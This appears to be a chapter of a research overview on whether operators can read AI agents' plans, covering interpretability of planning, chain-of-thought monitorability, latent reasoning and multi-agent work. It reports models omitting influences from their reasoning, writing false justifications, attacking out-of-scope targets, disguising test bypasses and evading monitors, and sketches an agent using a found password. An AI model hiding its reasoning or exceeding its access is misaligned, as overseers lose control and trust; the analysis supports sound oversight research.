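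The square where Leela's second move would land was unusually important to its choice of first move. Patching this square in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to lowering a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, was equivalent to lowering it from 50 to about 37 per cent. A probe could also identify the second move with 92 per cent accuracy.

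Leela therefore passes the decoding and intervention tests, at least on these puzzles. The extra-time test does not apply, because the network computes every move in one pass of fixed length. The results were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from Leela's first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers more than one line of play, though this varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies the same mechanism, found that preferences learned in training can override it. A network may therefore look ahead correctly and still play a different move, in which case an operator who decoded the look-ahead would predict the wrong one.

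### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might write a rhyming couplet without planning the rhyme, looking for a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the second line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept, and traced how these features affect one another.

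The model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They then activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. In the couplet they examined most closely, the intervention worked only at the line break.

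Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had improvised the other poems or their method had missed the plans.

Results from later work on open models, whose weights anyone can download, are more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen count something as a plan only if it leads the model to produce the planned word and to prepare for it. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so to choose "an" the model must already represent the noun. They tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes. Only those with 14 billion parameters or more consistently succeeded, while the smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar words made the models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them helped medium-sized models that had failed.

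Rhyming couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen got the larger Qwen models to use a new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases by changing the features for the original rhyme into those for the new one. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but they made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did, so the models represented the rhyme in advance but did little to prepare for it.

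Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models and found an especially clear case of information that a model holds but does not use. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63 per cent of cases, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they were still relying on the last word of the first line. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models plan at the line break. According to Ma and Rui, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, had found the same reliance on the last word in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters. Size matters within the Qwen family, but it doesn't explain why Gemma-3-27B uses the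 rhyme information at the line break when the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not.

### Internal sub-goals and unspoken words

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025) deals with sub-goals much larger than a rhyme. These are courses of action that last for many steps, like the options of Sutton and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model explores by varying one token at a time, which makes success hard to find when rewards are rare. The paper instead applies reinforcement directly to controllers inside the model, a method it calls "internal RL". This worked in some cases where the usual training failed. If developers adopted it for agents, a model could select a sub-goal without putting it into words, but an identifiable controller might give researchers a definite place to look for that sub-goal.

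The most ambitious attempt so far to read a large model's unspoken reasoning is Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says, now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the model's activation in that layer at position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is its activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and a thousand different prompts. Applying J_ℓ to an activation, followed by the model's usual output step, gives a ranked list of the words that this activation tends to make the model say. Because of the averaging, the list shows what the model is ready to talk about in general, even if it never does so in the case at hand.

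Researchers used a lens that lists words associated with some of a model's activations. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests, the lists included "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output mentioned neither. For a model trained to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed the activations that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning, so those activations do more than reflect the model's knowledge.

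The paper compares them to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use at once. It takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind that theory, put several rounds of questions to the team, which revised its report partly in response. The two then wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

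A list of words gives an operator much less information than a plan would. If "password" and "secretly" appeared while the cloud agent was listing idle machines, the infrastructure team would have good reason to stop the agent. But the team could not tell from the words which account the agent meant to open next, or which step would be irreversible. The lens also works best for concepts that fit into a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

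### Could operators rely on this?

These results suggest that if a model's plans are in its activations, operators might one day be able to read them there, even when the model writes nothing about them or writes something false.

One objection is that a probe detects only what a researcher thought to look for. Bush and colleagues knew the rules of Sokoban and could guess which concepts a planner would need. The infrastructure team could train a probe to predict which machines its agent will shut down, but that probe would not reveal a plan to collect passwords. The team has the same problem when it infers an agent's goal from the agent's actions and the true goal is missing from the team's list of possible goals.

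Some of the newer methods reduce this problem because they don't start from a chosen concept. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel in the Sokoban network, and the Jacobian lens ranks the model's whole vocabulary. A team might also look only for a few known dangers, such as the use of a borrowed password. But people still have to interpret what these methods find. Even in the Sokoban network, which has only 1.29 million parameters, Taufeeque and colleagues left 21 of the 96 channels unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A lens that produces words may also miss concepts that have no word.

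The other objection is that the clearest results come from small networks or short plans. Sokoban shows the whole board at once and has only four kinds of move. Ma and Rui's models produced the rhyming word about eight tokens after the line break on average, while an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. It is also unclear whether language models form much longer plans. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined internal states during chain-of-thought reasoning and found a "myopic planning horizon". The states mainly supported the next local step and held little information about the route to the answer. Earlier studies had found that early internal states predict later reasoning steps quite well, so the question is not settled. A probe may also miss a plan that the network stores in a more complicated form.

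Larger models may come to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models were better at both choosing a future word and preparing for it. They also suggest that reinforcement learning could strengthen planning, because training a model on its own output exposes it to the results of its own bad planning. Developers train agents in a similar way. The tools work to some extent on large models, as the Jacobian lens shows, but nobody has yet used them to decode a multi-step plan from a language model and confirm it by intervention, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with a Sokoban-playing network.

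A short internal horizon might help operators, because a model that can hold only a few steps in its activations will have to write a longer plan down, where people can read it. This depends on developers not replacing written reasoning with internal states. But an agent with an unstated aim does not need to hold the whole plan at once. Like the people in Bratman's account, it can act on a partial plan and work out each step when it gets there, as long as something in its context keeps leading it back to the same aim.

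## Written reasoning as a record of the plan

A model that can hold only a few steps of a plan in its activations has to keep the rest elsewhere, and most current agents keep it in their chain of thought. An operator who reads it may see a plan while the agent is still forming it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommended that developers invest in reading this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could lose it through their own design decisions.

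### Why long problems make a model write

A language model computes each token by passing numbers up through a fixed series of layers. A layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, at the current position and at earlier positions in the text. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the model can therefore perform only a limited number of steps before it produces a token. Once it has written down an intermediate result, its first layer can read that result, and the model can use all its layers again for the next step.

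Suppose the cloud agent has to shut down forty machines, many of which depend on one another. It may see in one pass that nothing depends on machine 7. But which machine it can safely stop next depends on which ones it has already stopped, so the agent has to write the order down as it works it out, using the text as working memory. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), earlier research had shown that when tasks are difficult enough, the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation.

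Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* puts a number on the limit, building on a definition from Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations, each dependent on the last, that a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a standard language model it is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations at each position, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per position and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If the text doubles in length, the depth grows by only 60, because every written token interrupts the unreadable chain. Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000.

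People may not be able to understand what a model writes, even if it has to write out its reasoning. The reason to expect ordinary language is that the model first learned to predict human text, and using words with their human meanings helped it do so. Later training can weaken this tendency.

The argument also covers only the steps that a task requires. To stop forty machines in the right order, the agent must write down which depends on which, but not why it is stopping them. An operator who reads the text is therefore more likely to find the agent's next steps than its aim.

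### Text that does the work and text that goes with it

Models sometimes need their written reasoning to reach a result, but in other cases they could have reached the same result in a single pass without it. Researchers can tell which is the case by removing or replacing the text and checking whether the result changes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, contains a clear example of the second kind. Researchers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else in its chain of thought. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then gave the correct answer. Astra did not need the text as working memory to recall the fact, so it could write about anything.

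Written reasoning that leaves out what led a model to its answer is usually still on the subject, which makes the omission harder to recognise. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and did not mention the hints.

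These results show that a model's written reasoning can leave out influences on its decision. They do less to weaken the working-memory argument, because a model can copy an answer from a hint in one pass without writing about it. But an agent's worst decisions may be just as easy. If the cloud agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, deciding to use it takes no more reasoning than following a hint. However, the agent would probably have to write out its reasoning to execute a long plan with that password.

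Written reasoning can contain information about an influence it doesn't mention. Exame also describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, presented in July 2026, in which a hint shaped the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a test for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. In the cloud case, the agent might never write that it had found a password, but if its next steps all relied on access to twelve accounts, a careful reader could work out that something had changed.

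### Scoring what a reader can predict

An operator may not need every cause of a decision, as long as the text allows a correct prediction about what the agent will do. OpenAI measures this property, monitorability, with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The Astra system card explains how they work. One model performs a task, a second model called the monitor answers a question about what the first one did, and a grader supplies the correct answer. There are three types of test:

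- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process test uses a problem with few possible solutions, such as one that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

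Process tests come closest to following a plan, since they concern the route as well as the result.

The score, g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

TPR is the share of cases with the property that are flagged by the monitor, and TNR is the share of cases without it that are cleared. Suppose the cloud agent uses a borrowed password in 5 runs out of 100. A monitor that never flags a run is right 95 per cent of the time but has a TPR × TNR of 0 × 1 = 0. Another monitor catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 95. It is right only 80 per cent of the time but scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and it is much more useful to the infrastructure team.

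In these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and monitorability generally rose as the reasoning grew longer. Both findings fit the idea that models do more of their problem-solving in the written reasoning when it is longer.

Extra text can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19 per cent of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give the number of records or explain the drop in detection. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. The institute also pointed out that models from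 the same family may share blind spots. With so little detail, the result cannot overturn the broader finding that reading the text usually helps, but it is a good reason to test a monitor both with and without the text.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At most reasoning lengths, monitors did worse on Astra whether they read only its chain of thought or also saw its actions. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra. In two of the test environments this was a real improvement, because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. In others, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

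Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out the evidence that a monitor needed, and produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap disappeared. The gap remained in a few environments, including one in which researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent medical justification. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with hints.

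Astra also needs less written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in writing, it could do far more than earlier models, even on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer and so leave no room to reason in the answer itself. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning, measured by how long they take a person, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to let customers turn the reasoning off, but a model with this ability can keep its chain of thought short on its own.

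Models' ability to control their written reasoning has also changed. In March 2026, results from a test called CoT-Control gave grounds for optimism, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* indicates. The test asks models to solve a problem while following an instruction about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models complied less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed the mistake and then used it four more times. Six months later, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases where its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking at that length.

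If a model can shape its written reasoning on request, an operator has less reason to assume that the text records only what the model needed to write. This ability does not show that the model deceives anyone, as the business magazine Inc. Russia notes in its account of later OpenAI research. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal reasoning that a task required.

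OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model misbehaves less. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, monitors that read both reasoning and actions had become less reliable on Astra, so part of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Written reasoning is still informative. The AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated security exercises where it could attack targets outside its task. In the subset of runs most likely to produce such attacks, Astra always considered in its chain of thought which targets were in scope, but it often went on to attack targets that were not. An operator reading the chain of thought would have learned that Astra was considering the limit, which its actions alone might not have revealed until too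 late. But the operator could not have reliably told from this whether Astra would respect the limit.

The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect signs of monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning. Better text prediction during initial training and some changes in architecture let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

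The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a text, in view of the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that models with lower perplexity can reliably do more without writing. This makes the problem awkward for developers, who lower perplexity because it makes models better at nearly everything. Astra's results cannot be blamed on a single mistake in training if the main cause is general progress.

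### Reward pressure on the text

Developers can also damage written reasoning by rewarding or punishing what it contains. Suppose the cloud agent receives a reward of 1 for using the borrowed password and 0.6 for doing the job without it, but a grader reads its chain of thought and subtracts 0.5 whenever it mentions the password. The agent then receives 0.5 if it uses the password and mentions it, but still receives 1 if it uses the password without mentioning it. The penalty was meant to discourage use of the password, but training will favour using it and leaving it out of the written reasoning.

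The standard response is for the training software to remove the chain of thought before passing a run to the grader, so that the reward depends only on actions and final outputs. In the example, using the password then earns a reward of 1 whether or not the agent mentions it in its reasoning, so the agent gains nothing by leaving it out. Developers give up the tempting option of correcting bad behaviour by punishing a bad intention as soon as it appears in the text.

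This removes only the direct pressure. Reinforcement learning makes every token of a successful run more likely, including the reasoning tokens, so the reasoning can still change in any way that helps the model earn its reward. The same network also writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns for one may carry over to the other. For instance, if graders punish final reports that mention passwords, the agent may stop mentioning passwords in its reasoning too.

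OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of this kind affected Astra, but the model's control over its reasoning still rose during reinforcement learning. This is surprising because, according to The Decoder, the study behind the March results found that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers reduced control by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published the system card. Hiding the reasoning from graders seems necessary, but Astra's case suggests that it is not enough.

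A more active reply is to reward text for being informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an additional stage of training that does this without a monitor or any labelled examples. Their reward is based on mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a given task, with C as the chain of thought and Y as the model's output, it is

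I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the cloud agent is equally likely to ask for access or to use the password, H(Y) is one bit. Reasoning that shows which it will do leaves no uncertainty, so it provides one bit of information, while an unrelated paragraph about sunlight on a desk provides none.

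Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one with compressed reasoning and one whose reasoning had become obscure through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict. The method may do less to reveal an agent's aims. A reader can fully predict the next action from "I will use the password", so the reasoning scores the full bit even if the agent never writes why it wants access.

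### Compressed and private wording

Written reasoning adds expense and delay, which gives developers a reason to shorten it. Suppose they subtract a small amount λ from the reward for each token, so that a run with reward R and n tokens scores R − λn. A sentence then improves the expected score only if it raises the expected reward by more than λ times its length in tokens. A remark that would help an operator, such as "I need this access only to list idle machines", does nothing for the result, so training will tend to remove it. Intermediate results survive because later steps depend on them, but in a form that suits the model and not necessarily a human reader.

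When a model's written reasoning first drifts from ordinary language, people can still follow it. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5 Thinking wrote "We need answer multiple choice". Later, a model might replace phrases with symbols or give ordinary words private meanings, and some reasoning models do occasionally produce passages that people cannot read. Redwood Research's depth measure does not detect these changes because it counts tokens as readable if the model originally learned them from human material, even when later training has made the reasoning illegible in practice.

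*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes giving a capable language model a standard prompt to rate a chain of thought for legibility, meaning only that the text is readable, and coverage, meaning how fully it contains the reasoning behind the answer. The method takes little enough compute to run throughout training, so developers could notice a decline before they finished training a model. But the rating model might understand wording that a person would not, in which case a good score would be of limited use to a human operator.

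Wording can also become less clear about what a model is doing while every sentence stays readable. In one set of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modularisation, the practice of dividing code into separate parts. GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI finds Astra's wording more ambiguous but does not regard it as proof of deliberate concealment. A readability rating would probably not detect this problem, and comparing the text with the code the model wrote would be more likely to reveal it.

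Operators can reduce compression by paying for longer reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that in earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought could sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power. For a company with millions of requests a day, that may be too expensive for every task, but it could still be worthwhile for an agent about to make an irreversible change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the messages agents send one another can also drift until people can't understand them.

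### Reasoning that never becomes text

Latent reasoning goes further than compression because the model carries an intermediate result forward as numbers without writing it down. Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced the best-known method, Coconut, in 2024.

In an ordinary model, the last layer produces a list of activations, h. The model turns h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software selects one token. The selected token has its own list of numbers, which enters the first layer as the next input. Coconut changes this cycle as follows:

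1. The model reads the question in the usual way.
2. Where the reasoning would begin, a marker switches the model into a latent mode.
3. The model skips the choice of a token and feeds h straight back into its first layer. It repeats this for a set number of steps.
4. A second marker ends the latent mode, and the model writes its answer as ordinary text.

Developers train such a model by starting with examples of written reasoning and replacing the written steps with latent ones, a few at a time. Because no token interrupts the chain, they can adjust each latent step directly according to how much it helped later steps. Nothing in this process encourages h to stay close to readable text.

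A latent step can carry much more than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while 8,192 activations stored with 16 bits each have room for 131,072. This is why a single internal state can hold several candidate paths at once. Let u be the direction in the activations that stands for asking the administrator, and v the direction for using the password. The state

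h = 0.6u + 0.4v

represents both options and gives more weight to the first. On the next pass, the model can work out some consequences of each and shift the weights if one of them leads nowhere. A written token would have had to name one option or the other. The Sokoban network did something similar when it extended several routes at the same time. That a state has room for several paths does not prove that a trained model uses it in this way, and in a real network the directions may overlap and interfere with one another.

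Such a model leaves no written trace of the option it rejected, so an operator would not learn that the agent had considered the password. The unreadable chain also becomes far longer. Redwood Research calculates the depth of a latent reasoner by multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps. For the 60-layer model described earlier, a thousand latent steps would give a depth of 5.16 million instead of 5,160.

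As of late 2026, no leading developer is publicly known to have used Coconut in a frontier model, though companies disclose little about their architectures. Astra uses a related but more limited technique. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that part of the model is a looped transformer, in which the numbers pass through the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. The loops add hidden computation to each token, but the model still writes tokens and reads them back. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning writer, points out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model could also do more computation between tokens.

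How much the loops matter depends on how many there are. Sixty layers used twice have about the same depth as 120 layers used once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the reports by saying that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI is also quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Redwood Research considers the cause of the lower monitorability unclear and thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly. These positions are compatible, because a deeper model could need less text without being better at controlling the text it writes. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing.

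Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Once a developer has a looped model, adding loops may be easier than building a deeper network, and competitors could go further than OpenAI did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. Depth would suit such a standard because developers can calculate it from the design before training. Measuring depth would not replace testing monitorability, because two models of equal depth can write very different amounts of text.

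Another proposal, from *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), is to train a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text that a monitor can check. The translation could omit things or make them up, just as a chain of thought can. The working-memory argument gives no reason to trust it, because the first model would not depend on the translation to do its work. Researchers would have to test it by intervention, as they did with plans decoded from the Sokoban network.

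The roadmap also recommends testing which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. For the cloud agent, the infrastructure team could turn reasoning off in a test account and leave a password where the agent will come across it. If the agent still uses the password, an innocent or empty chain of thought in the real accounts is only weak evidence that it hasn't used passwords it found there.

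## Parallel, speculative and recursive work

An operator can read a chain of thought from top to bottom because one agent wrote it while doing one thing at a time. Developers increasingly let agents work in other ways, partly to save time and partly because many jobs are too big for a single context window. Work is parallel if several lines of reasoning or action run at the same time. It is speculative if a system starts it before it's clear whether the result will be needed, and drops it if it isn't. Delegation is recursive if an agent's sub-agents may start sub-agents of their own.

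Parallel, speculative and recursive work often occur together, but each can occur alone. Suppose the cloud agent now has permission to work in all twelve accounts. If it starts a sub-agent for each account, the work is parallel. If it starts reading a machine's usage log while it is waiting to learn whether the machine is running, the work is speculative. If the sub-agent in account 3 hands the databases to another agent and waits for the result, the work is recursive, even though only one agent is working at any moment.

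### Reasoning in several threads

A crude way to make a model reason in parallel is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. The attempts never affect one another, so they repeat a lot of work. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, instead trained a model to divide up its own reasoning. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. From 1, 4, 6 and 8, for instance, one can make 10 as (8 − 6) × (4 + 1). The model works as follows:

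1. A parent thread reasons in the ordinary way until it issues a "spawn" command with a list of messages.
2. Each message starts a child thread. The child runs the same model but receives only its own message, not the rest of the parent's text.
3. The children search different parts of the puzzle at the same time.
4. A child ends with a "join" command and chooses what to send back.
5. When every child has finished, the parent continues from its own earlier text and the returned messages.

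*ThreadWeaver* (2025), a later system of this type, also keeps threads from reading one another before they join. In Countdown, a child thread that succeeds returns only its solution, and one that fails returns no path. The parent's text contains the answer but not why other routes failed. To learn that, an operator has to find the child threads' texts, if they were saved.

Pan and colleagues first trained the model to imitate searches by a conventional solver, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 75.5 to 83.4 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a model that had to write its whole search in one sequence within the same context window. The average number of child threads rose from 6.1 to 8.2, although the training did not directly reward using more threads. When the researchers made the model use ten threads every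 time, its accuracy was 83.2 per cent before reinforcement learning and 83.3 per cent after. So the model had mainly learned to search more widely, without getting better at choosing what to try.

### A coordinator that learns to start sub-agents

That model had only 228 million parameters and solved only number puzzles. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has trained a much larger one to divide up work such as searching the web and reading long documents. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coordinator that creates sub-agents as it needs them and gives each a task. Training changes only the coordinator, while the sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. If they were all trained together, it would be hard to tell which sub-agents deserved the reward, because the final answer can be correct even when some of them did their part badly.

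The coordinator's reward for a run is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

Here r_perf measures how well the run solved the task. r_parallel rewards the coordinator for starting sub-agents, since otherwise it can end up doing everything itself. But a coordinator could earn that reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". r_finish therefore rewards sub-tasks that sub-agents complete. Moonshot lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only r_perf counts.

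It also limits each run by its critical steps, the ones that determine how long the run takes. If the run has T stages, this number is

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ),

where S_main,ₜ is the number of steps the coordinator takes in stage t, and S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ is the number taken by its i-th sub-agent. Suppose the coordinator spends one step starting three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage has 41 critical steps, although the system took 63 in all. If the coordinator adds twenty more sub-agents that take 40 steps each, the stage still has 41 critical steps, but an operator has 800 more to follow. The measure gives the coordinator little reason to start agents it doesn't need, but it also doesn't charge for the extra reading.

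Moonshot trained the coordinator on tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, and left it to discover parallel work without instructions to do so in the prompts. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, the swarm has no predefined roles. An operator therefore can't learn its structure once and rely on it afterwards, as one can with a company's organisation chart.

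On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm raised the model's score from 60.6 to 78.4 per cent. On another search test, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists 300 and 4,000 for K2.5's successor, K2.6, but treats these figures as product claims that outsiders cannot reproduce.

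### No single order of events

A single agent's steps follow one sequence, but two agents that take two steps each can interleave them in six ways, and five agents that take ten steps each can do so in about 5 × 10³¹ ways. Timestamps show which order occurred, but that order may not explain anything.

Suppose the sub-agent in account 3 deletes an old backup at 10:04, and at 10:05 the sub-agent in account 7 shuts down and erases the server with the only other copy. Neither agent had read anything the other wrote, and when each one checked, a second copy did exist. Neither transcript contains a decision to destroy both copies, but in a log sorted by time, the second action looks like a reckless response to the first. To understand the loss, the infrastructure team has to know what each agent had read before it acted, as well as when it acted.

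The team also has more than one next step to predict. At 10:04, one agent may be about to delete something while another is still listing machines and a third is waiting for an answer. Halting them all at once stops each agent at a different point in its work. Stopping when it is safe for account 7 may leave account 3 half migrated, so the whole system may have no good stopping point unless somebody builds one in.

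### Acting on a guess

Agents spend much of their time waiting, and Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, use that time for guesses. They took the idea from microprocessors, which run some instructions before they know whether the program will need them. In the cloud case, it would work like this:

1. The agent receives a list of running machines and starts to work out what to do next, which takes several seconds.
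2. A smaller, faster model predicts that it will read the usage log of machine 12.
3. The harness fetches the log at once.
4. The agent makes its actual decision. If it asks for the same log, the result is already there. If it asks for something else, the harness discards the guess and carries out the real request.

In games, online shopping and web search, the faster models predicted the next action correctly up to 55 per cent of the time, which reduced delays by up to 20 per cent. Ye and colleagues call the method lossless because the system commits to a guess only if the agent makes the same choice. However, the record also includes guesses that the agent never chose. With one guess per step and 55 per cent accuracy, there are 45 of these for every 100 real actions. With three different guesses per step, at most one can be right, so at least 200 of the 300 guesses are wrong.

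A system can also predict what a tool will return. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) calls this observation prediction. The main agent starts its next round of reasoning from the predicted result while it waits for the real one. Suppose the cloud agent asks to open account 5, and the small model predicts a refusal. The agent begins to write that it should look for a password. The tool then grants access, so the harness discards that reasoning.

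If the team finds that passage in the log without a label, it may think the agent ignored a refusal that never happened. If the harness deletes the passage, the team loses evidence of what the agent would do if someone refused it access. A wrong guess about the next action is much weaker evidence, because it came from the smaller model. To use the log properly, an operator needs to know which model produced each branch, what that model was responding to, and whether the system kept the result.

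Designers of these systems try to prevent dropped branches from doing damage. *Speculate with Memory* runs actions ahead only if they are on a fixed list of read-only types, such as database reads. *AOSpec* (2026) goes further by using sandboxes, closed environments that can undo changes to files and running programs. It does not speculate on effects that a sandbox cannot contain, so the agent could delete a file on a guess but could not send an e-mail on one.

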